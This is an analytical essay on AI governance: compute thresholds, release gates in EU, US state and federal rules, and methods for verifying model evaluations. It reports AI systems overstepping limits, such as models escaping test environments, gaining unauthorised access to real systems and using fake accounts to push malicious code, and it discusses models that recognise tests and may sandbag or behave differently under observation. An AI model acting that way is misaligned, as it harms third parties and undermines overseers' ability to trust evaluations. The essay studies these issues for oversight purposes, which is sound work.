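Most of this progress has come in work that a small team can do with a rented chip or its own software. On-chip meters require companies such as Nvidia to redesign their products, which they have little commercial reason to do. The published tests have also been small, using single chips, machines of up to eight chips or simulated data. A trial on a cluster of thousands of chips, with a skilled team trying to cheat, would give much better evidence of whether an account accurate to 5% is achievable.

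Scher and Thiergart argue that until the missing technology exists, governments can often make up for it with more access. Inspectors could count the chips, install cameras and look at the code for a while. Some companies might agree to this for their own regulator, but a rival state would be asked to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

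## Deciding which models must be tested before release

Even a regulator that accurately accounts for a data centre's chips still has to test the models trained on them. Good tests can take experts weeks, so no government can test every model that developers release. A testing rule must therefore first specify which models it covers.

Laws and company policies use two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set number of operations. A capability threshold covers any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon.

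A compute threshold can take effect before a model exists, because developers plan their compute before training starts. A capability threshold can only be applied once there is a model to test, and by then the model may already be able to do harm. Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

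### Estimating training compute

The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

The six comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight for every token. Working out how each weight contributed to the error takes about four more. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

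6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

European Union law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶, so a model trained with an amount of compute between the two is presumed to pose a systemic risk in Europe but doesn't count as a frontier model in California.

Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula counts only those weights. A model with a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them at a time would take 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It would fall below both thresholds despite having two and a half times as many weights.

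The formula covers the main training run, and legislators must decide what else to count. California adds the compute a developer spends on later fine-tuning and other modifications. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* doubts that this wording captures what makes reasoning models capable, since part of their ability comes from computing for longer when they answer.

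A developer knows all these numbers, but outsiders usually have to guess them for closed models, because the leading companies rarely publish how many weights a model has or how many tokens it was trained on.

### A filter or a measure of danger

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. Like Sastry and colleagues, they value compute because it is measurable and tends to rise with capability. Cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies, which could not afford such a large training run. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, and they would leave the choice of safeguards to the evaluations that follow.

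Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. One reason is that developers can improve a model without a larger training run, for example by using better data. Hooker also objects that governments chose 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ without much justification. She prefers thresholds that change as the field does, combined with other indicators of risk.

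One of Hooker's examples is Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that outperforms the older Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Llama 3 8B learned from about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B from 3.5 trillion, so by the formula, training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10²⁴ for Falcon. The smaller model therefore needed about a fifth of the compute, though it has only 4% of the weights. Compute is still a rough measure if it can mislead by a factor of five, because the European and Californian thresholds are only a factor of ten apart.

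Much of this disagreement depends on what happens to a model above the threshold. If the developer only has to run some tests, the developer of a harmless model loses only time and money, and Hooker's criticism is somewhat weaker. The criticism is just as strong for dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody has to test them.

### How a fixed threshold ages

That second error grows as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a wide uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months.

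Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in December 2026, in a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The compute needed to reproduce it would have to halve 3.3 times to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, which takes about 27 months at the central rate. By the spring of 2029, a developer could reproduce the capability without crossing even the EU's threshold. The wait would be 17 months at the fast end of the range, which is about what Ball's estimate of a 400% annual efficiency gain implies, and nearly four years at the slow end.

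These rates may not hold for every developer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain came from changes that help larger training runs more, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Progress for small models has therefore been much slower than the average suggests. Both studies measured how well models predict text, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill could fall more slowly or faster, and much faster if a developer can copy the skill from a stronger model's outputs.

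The number of models above the compute threshold keeps growing because developers keep spending more on training. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed it. They expected the world's total AI compute to grow about fourfold a year, estimated the share that would go into training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in earlier years. In 2023, for example, 90% of training compute went into models that each used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

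| | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Released by April 2025 | about 30 | 2 |
| Forecast for the end of 2028, median | 165 | 81 |
| Forecast, 90% range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

If the number grew at a steady rate from 30 to 165, it would be about 65 in December 2026. Akimitsu's count of 164 frontier models for 2025 is not comparable, because it uses a much wider definition. Any count of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP relies on outsiders' estimates of unpublished training runs. Kumar and Manning expect their figures to be somewhat low, because their data include only models notable enough for researchers to record. But some of the models they count are available only in China, and European law would not apply to those.

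If the threshold stays fixed, the list of models that must be tested therefore grows each year, while a growing share of the models that worry the regulator falls below the threshold. Raising the threshold shortens the list but exempts more of those models, and lowering it does the reverse.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. It would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough for a regulator to examine each one. But a developer couldn't tell whether the rule applied without knowing how much compute its largest rival had used. A model would also drop off the list once someone else completed a training run more than ten times larger, though it would be no less dangerous. A moving threshold would therefore suit a government that wants early warning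 of new capabilities, but it would do little to keep existing capabilities scarce.

### Thresholds based on what a model can do

Capability thresholds are defined directly by the dangerous things a model can do. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found such thresholds in nine of them. The policies mostly cover the same dangers, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, but they set the thresholds at different levels.

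A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the harm with a world without generative AI. Meta's policy depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so its baseline includes whatever else is available. The choice of baseline matters a great deal over time, because if each new model adds only a little to what its predecessors could do, none of them uniquely enables anything, even though the last may be far more useful to an attacker than the first. A comparison with 2021 would count all of the improvement since then.

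A capability threshold is also circular, because a developer must test a model to learn whether the rule requires testing it. In practice, laws use compute to decide which developers must run evaluations, then base the required safeguards on the results.

Developers write most of these thresholds themselves. The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted by METR, has companies define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 likewise requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use and to comply with their own published framework. A developer can therefore break the law by ignoring its thresholds, though California's law allows it to choose lenient ones.

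### Who can stop a release

A release gate is a rule or procedure that a model must satisfy before the public can use it. The table compares four gates by who could stop a release, what published grounds they could use, and how much an outsider could check.

| Gate | Which models | Who can stop a release | Published ground | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or by the Commission's decision | European Commission, usually after release | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | The law and the Code, but not a developer's full risk report |
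| California, Senate Bill 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | Nobody under this law | None | The developer's framework and release report |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Nobody under this law | None | Similar to California |
| Executive Order 14409 | Those above a classified score for cyber capability | Nobody under the order | None | The order itself, but not the threshold or the framework |

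### Europe, California and New York

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act covers models with "high-impact capabilities", as shown by evaluation or by a decision of the European Commission. Training with more than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a model has them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicts that this threshold will matter more in practice than the word "presumption" implies. It gives regulators a starting point, while the Act's other language is so vague that it is unclear whether even GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would count as general-purpose.

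A developer whose model meets the compute condition must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

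The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Those that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model's risks, normally before release, and publish a summary if needed to address those risks. The AI Office can therefore see far more than the public. An outsider could confirm that the Commission had ordered a withdrawal, because the model would disappear from the market, but would struggle to judge whether the Commission was right not to act against another model.

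A withdrawal also works only on a closed model, because people who have downloaded published weights can go on using the model.

California's law has been in force since January 2026, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their frameworks and, when they release a model, a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Readers can check the report against the framework for broken promises, but they can't see the underlying tests, and developers may redact trade secrets and security details. The law doesn't let officials block a model, even if the developer's own report describes it as dangerous.

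New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's law, and those amendments removed the ban. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

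### Executive Order 14409

The US federal government uses a capability threshold rather than a compute threshold. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It instructs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

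A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who receive the model next, so that these partners can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

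The order's benchmark measures only cyber capability, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if major developers decline, if the criteria are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order sets no penalty for declining, but in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise developers that staying out may put them at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners.

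### How GPT-5.6 came out

The government intervened in a release before it had worked out any of these details. OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, since about the end of May. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed its export control on Anthropic's two most capable models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the department did not publicly disclose a specific threat. Later that month two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

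OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, which would give it much more control than just being told who they were. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

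Officials published no standard that GPT-5.6 had failed to meet. An anonymous source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a reference to an Anthropic model. OpenAI published a milder assessment. It reported that Sol, the most powerful version, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some components of an attack, but had not built a complete working attack by itself under the conditions tested. OpenAI therefore placed Sol below "Critical", the highest level in its own policy. Outsiders could read this assessment but could not repeat the tests, and they had no government assessment to compare it with.

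The two sides also disagree about whether the government ever gave permission. A source told Axios that OpenAI had received a green light. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rest entirely with the companies. The official is right about the order, but the statement fits less well with another source's account that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

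The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the export control on Anthropic's models showed other developers what might happen if they refused. The timing supports this, since OpenAI accepted the limits two weeks after the control. But OpenAI was already working with officials before then, so fear may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI said it disliked the arrangement but accepted it as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. A company would have reason to say this whether it faced a threat or just expected cooperation to be quicker.

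The June order gave nobody the legal power to stop the release of GPT-5.6, though a request was enough to delay it by about two weeks.

### A framework the public cannot read

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the procedure for future models. In early August the White House said they had finished on time, but it did not publish the procedure. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the government would share the threshold for coverage only with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

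Outsiders know the document's contents mainly from people who attended briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. The government is to keep the models in highly secure environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them. The logs could help an auditor find out whether an official had misused a model, if the auditor were allowed to see them. Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they would release. Testing those versions makes the results more relevant to the public, but the government does not see earlier versions that the company's own staff are already using.

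The framework leaves out open-weight models, although Daily Signal's sources say the government could add them later. Secrecy may reduce participation even among the developers the framework is meant for. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies outside the briefings might not volunteer for a review whose terms they don't know.

There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark classified. Its questions could reveal useful techniques to attackers, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold. These reasons apply much less to the rest of the framework. Publishing how long a review lasts, who can extend it, or how a developer can challenge a decision would not reveal attack techniques.

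Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued for the text of the AI framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced the suit in September. The group also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority and its trusted partners. On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under three exemptions, one of which protects classified information. In August a White House official had defended not publishing the framework by saying that unclassified things need not be broadcast to everyone, which suggested that it was not classified.

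OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the company's first to cross its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and OpenAI began releasing it in phases on 3 September, at first only to businesses (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI's policy, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development but does not rule out releasing it. Anyone can read that policy and ask whether OpenAI followed it, but outsiders cannot do the same for the federal review because the government has published neither the score that would bring GPT-6 Astra under review nor the rules for what happens next.

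## Whether an evaluation result can be verified

Even if the US government published its threshold and every developer published its scores, an outsider would still have to decide whether to believe the scores. A developer that announces "our model passed" is claiming that the model that passed is the one customers now use, that the test took place as the developer described it, and that the score reflects what the model can and will do outside the test.

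Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. A developer can run a test correctly and then change the model, which Ball observes that developers do almost weekly. It may also be well known which model was tested, but not what the test consisted of. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 records of past tests. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026. Although Anthropic had full access to its own records, it was wrong about how that test had run until August, when it found the case while collecting records to share with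 the evaluator METR.

An evaluation result can also mislead even when evaluators tested the stated model and followed the stated procedure. The test may have been too easy, or the model may have behaved differently when it recognised that it was being tested.

### Fingerprints and sealed hardware

The simplest evidence that a deployed model is the one that was tested is a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights. The developer publishes the hash before the test, and an inspector later computes the hash of the file on the machines that serve customers. The two hashes will differ just as much after a harmless correction as after dangerous retraining, so a developer that updates its model every week would have to repeat the test each time or persuade the regulator that an old result still applies.

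A hash covers only the file of model weights. The product customers use also includes filters, standing instructions, tools and limits on how long the model may compute, and changing any of these can change what a customer gets from the same weights.

An inspector also needs to know that the file on the server is the one producing the answers. *TOPLOC* proposes a compact fingerprint of the numbers that a model computes internally as it answers. In the paper's tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. But the inspector has to repeat the calculation to compare fingerprints, which requires a copy of the weights, and the developer of a closed model will not want to hand those over.

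Confidential computing avoids this. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system around a secure enclave, a part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The system works in four steps.

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and signs a statement of what it is running. The developer and the auditor check the signature, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
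3. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and publishes a single overall score, with a signed statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
4. When the model goes into service, another enclave loads it, compares its hash with the published one and stops if they differ. Each answer then carries a signature that links it to the tested model and its score.

Step 3 provides evidence about the procedure, and step 4 provides evidence about identity. The auditor never sees the weights, and the developer cannot train the model on the questions because it never sees them.

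The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. To fit the model into the enclave, Schnabl and colleagues compressed each weight to four bits. The enclave produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 for a less compressed version on an AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the AI chip's $0.12. (The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction is for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) Schnabl and colleagues think AI chips with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times, but those enclaves could not yet extend across several chips, and a frontier model needs dozens.

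On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the other version 58.9%, though part of that gap comes from a difference in how much text each could take in. A safety audit of a compressed model may therefore examine a weaker model than the one customers use, and so underestimate how dangerous the customers' version is.

Everyone also has to trust the enclave's maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could run the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each could rely on a signature from a maker it trusted. But every machine would then hold both the weights and the questions, and a flaw in any one machine could expose them.

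### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics rather than on trusted hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that ties it to those weights without revealing them. For each answer, it then computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without learning anything else about the weights.

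Many such systems turn each addition and multiplication in the computation into an equation, then pack all the equations into two polynomials that are identical only if every step was correct. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a billion and the checker compares the polynomials at a point picked at random from 10¹⁸ possibilities, a false computation has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing. The checker does not have to repeat the computation, but the prover has to do far more work than the computation itself requires.

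South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, first demonstrated zero-knowledge proofs of test results across a sample of real models. The proofs show that a model with secret weights reaches a stated score on public questions. They remained impractical for large language models. As late as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best zero-knowledge methods were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

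In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, which is much faster. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, about 17 billion of which are used for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the measurements. One H100 proves about 110 tokens a second, after a 39-minute preparation that the developer does once per model. Proving takes about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 seconds.

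At those rates, one H100 could prove the answers to a test of 1,000 such requests in about 2.6 hours, and a checker could verify them one after another in less than five hours. Few developers would accept a 72-fold computing cost to prove every answer. But a regulator could demand proof of one answer in a thousand, chosen after the developer had sent it. This would add about 7% to the computing cost of the service.

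| | Attestable Audits | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 8 billion weights, compressed | 400 billion weights, 17 billion in use at a time |
| Cost, compared with an ordinary AI chip | 48 times the price | 72 to 94 times the chip time |
| Hides the weights from the tester | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the questions from the developer | Yes | No, because the developer must run the model on them |
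| Depends on | The enclave's maker | The mathematics and the software |

The software could still have faults. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic's team does not promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match, so somebody has to compare them by hand, which outsiders can do because the code is public. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a rival system, Attestable. Its makers reported 53 tokens a second for Google's Gemma 4 31B but had, by 12 August, published nothing that would let anyone repeat the measurement.

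Identity therefore seems the easiest of the three claims to verify. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, reaches a similar view and notes that developers have their own reason to want proofs of identity, which would expose tampering by insiders. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could also help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

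How a test was run is harder to prove for the tests that matter most. A multiple-choice test can run entirely inside an enclave, but a test of hacking ability gives the model a network to attack, tools and perhaps hours to work. A proof about the model's replies does not cover the computers on that network. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the developer could have had such a proof for every one of Claude's replies and still missed the fault, because it was in the network connection.

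### A score is a lower bound

A test gives a lower bound on a model's capability. Building a working attack during a test proves that the model can do so, but a failure shows only that it failed with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. The gap between the lower bound and the model's true capability depends on *elicitation*, the tester's effort to draw out the model's best performance.

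The number of attempts alone can make a large difference to the result. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while an attacker who tries 200 times has a 98% chance. The tester would probably report that the model cannot do the task, even though an attacker could probably get it to succeed.

The tools a model can use during a test also affect its score. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to give models internet access in its cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after a model used that access against real people. AISI then introduced tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. A model that would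 have found something useful online may now score lower, so these safer tests can give a looser bound on what it can do.

The tester's access to the model affects the result even more directly. Someone who can use only the public product may be unable to tell whether the model lacks a skill or is refusing to use it. AISI has therefore tested models with their cyber safeguards switched off. This measures capability better, but the tested configuration deliberately differs from the one on sale. A regulator who wants to know both what the model can do and what the public can get from it needs two sets of results, with proof of which model and configuration produced each.

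Even a thorough test is limited to the best methods available at the time. Users may later find better ones or make the released model more capable.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators assume that a model performs as well as it can when they test its capabilities, and that it behaves as it would elsewhere when they test its conduct. Either assumption may be wrong if the model can detect the test.

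AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model behaves as its developers intend rather than whether it has some skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering earlier models, had already listed among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

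The 96% figure shows only that a model considered whether it was in a test. It may not have concluded that it was, and even if it did, it may have behaved no differently. But testers can no longer assume that a model behaves in a test as it ordinarily does, which makes a pass much weaker evidence of its ordinary behavior.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model would seriously misbehave in use. The regulator has a test that safe models always pass and that catches 90% of unsafe models that behave naturally. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe falls from 10% to about 1%. But suppose an unsafe model behaves well whenever it considers that it might be in a test, and it considers this 96% of the time. The test then catches 90% of the remaining 4%, or 3.6% of unsafe models, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only from 10% to 9.7%.

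The second calculation is a worst case, and the 96% figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 is close to it. But the regulator sees the same pass either way, so it needs other evidence to know whether that pass indicates a ninefold reduction in risk or almost none.

It can be hard to agree on that other evidence. After Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions during an AISI test in 2026, Anthropic and AISI both investigated and found it the most aggressive of the models they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Either better training or greater awareness of being evaluated would explain the improvement. The two organisations could not agree on what a good result meant, even though they have far more access to the models than almost anyone else.

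Testers learn what a model suspects largely from the reasoning text it writes before acting. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts about how AI systems may become harder to audit. By December, AISI had found that several properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening. If models put less of their reasoning into readable text, a future figure below 96% could mean either that models suspect tests less often or that testers can see less of what models suspect.

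### What outside evaluators may see

One remedy for ambiguous scores is to let outsiders examine other evidence too, such as internal reports, test records and data on how a company's own staff use its models. Developers grant this access voluntarily, and the terms vary from one review to the next.

The exercise with the most companies was a pilot in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents working inside their organisations. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In March, METR (2026) received Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 for review.

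A review in May shows that outsiders can find flaws in a developer's evidence and add evidence of their own. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model posed more than a very small risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research.

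The two organisations reached the same conclusion for different reasons, and the developer's reasons were not good enough. A reader who looked only at the conclusions would have missed this.

### METR's October review

The same thing happened in October on a larger question. Anthropic's August risk report claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

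In the *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities from testers, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all their behaviour without the company knowing. It also argues that misalignment limited to particular contexts would do little expected harm, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit any harm that began.

The three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but changed none of their conclusions.

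Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

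The public version of the risk report leaves out some examples that METR's reviewers saw, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without the review, anyone relying on the public version would have had too favourable a view of one of the main safeguards and no way to discover this. This is probably the best argument for giving evaluators access to unpublished material. But the public then has to rely on the evaluators, because nobody else can examine the examples and judge whether METR drew the right conclusion.

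METR's agreement is also weaker evidence than it appears. Any argument that a model is safe mainly because it lacks capability depends on capability tests, which give only a lower bound on what the model can do. That argument weakens with each more capable model. The review covered models as of July, so it provides little reassurance about Mythos 5.2, which followed in November.

The October reviewers did not have the broader access that Anthropic had since promised to independent evaluators. METR did have extensive access for a separate assessment of automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. This included access to a private version of the risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already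 crossed a threshold meant to give early warning.

This time the public could see much less of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the confidential details could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material, so readers know that important evidence is missing and roughly what kind it was. Two reviews do not establish a pattern, but this conflict between openness and confidentiality is likely to recur, because the evidence that best shows how fast a company is progressing will often be what its competitors most want.

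Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of verification is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or refute, and that evaluators should concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust an evaluator to report its findings honestly, but they would not have to trust its interpretation, and over time they could learn which evaluators do good work. The November redactions show how far a developer's interest in secrecy can limit publication, and Cotra accepts that full transparency is not achievable.

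### Who could accept which evidence

What counts as proof also depends on who is asking.

| | Identity | Procedure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own hashes and deployment records | Its own records, if it searches them for faults | Repeated tests with full access to the model |
| Domestic regulator | Attestation by secure hardware, backed by a right to inspect | Attestation, or a test run by its own staff | Its own tests, and reviews by evaluators it trusts |
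| Rival state | Zero-knowledge proofs that it can check at home | Zero-knowledge proofs, for tests that need no outside equipment | A demonstrated danger, but hardly ever a pass |

A developer doesn't need cryptography to know which model it tested. But even with full access to the model, it can be hard for the developer to tell what the result means. Anthropic, for example, has said it is uncertain about evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

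A domestic regulator can accept weaker technical evidence because it has legal powers. A company that forged an attestation would risk prosecution, and its staff might report it. According to noze, hardware attestation is available now, but the protection declared for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That gap is probably tolerable when a regulator is checking a company, but much less so between rival states, because a state that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own laboratories.

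A rival state would therefore do better with zero-knowledge proofs, which it can check on its own computers with software it has examined. These would show that certain answers came from a certain model, but not that the other state has no better model elsewhere. A review like METR's would not help much because it requires trust in the evaluator, and Beijing is unlikely to trust an American nonprofit whose review an American company has the right to redact.

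Testing is still useful because it can reveal danger even when it cannot establish safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs of AISI's test. During the test, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A regulator can act on that result without knowing whether the model suspected it was being tested, because it misbehaved either way.

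A clean result would have been much weaker evidence. If Mythos 5 had not misbehaved in any of the 43 runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still have been as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. That limit would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

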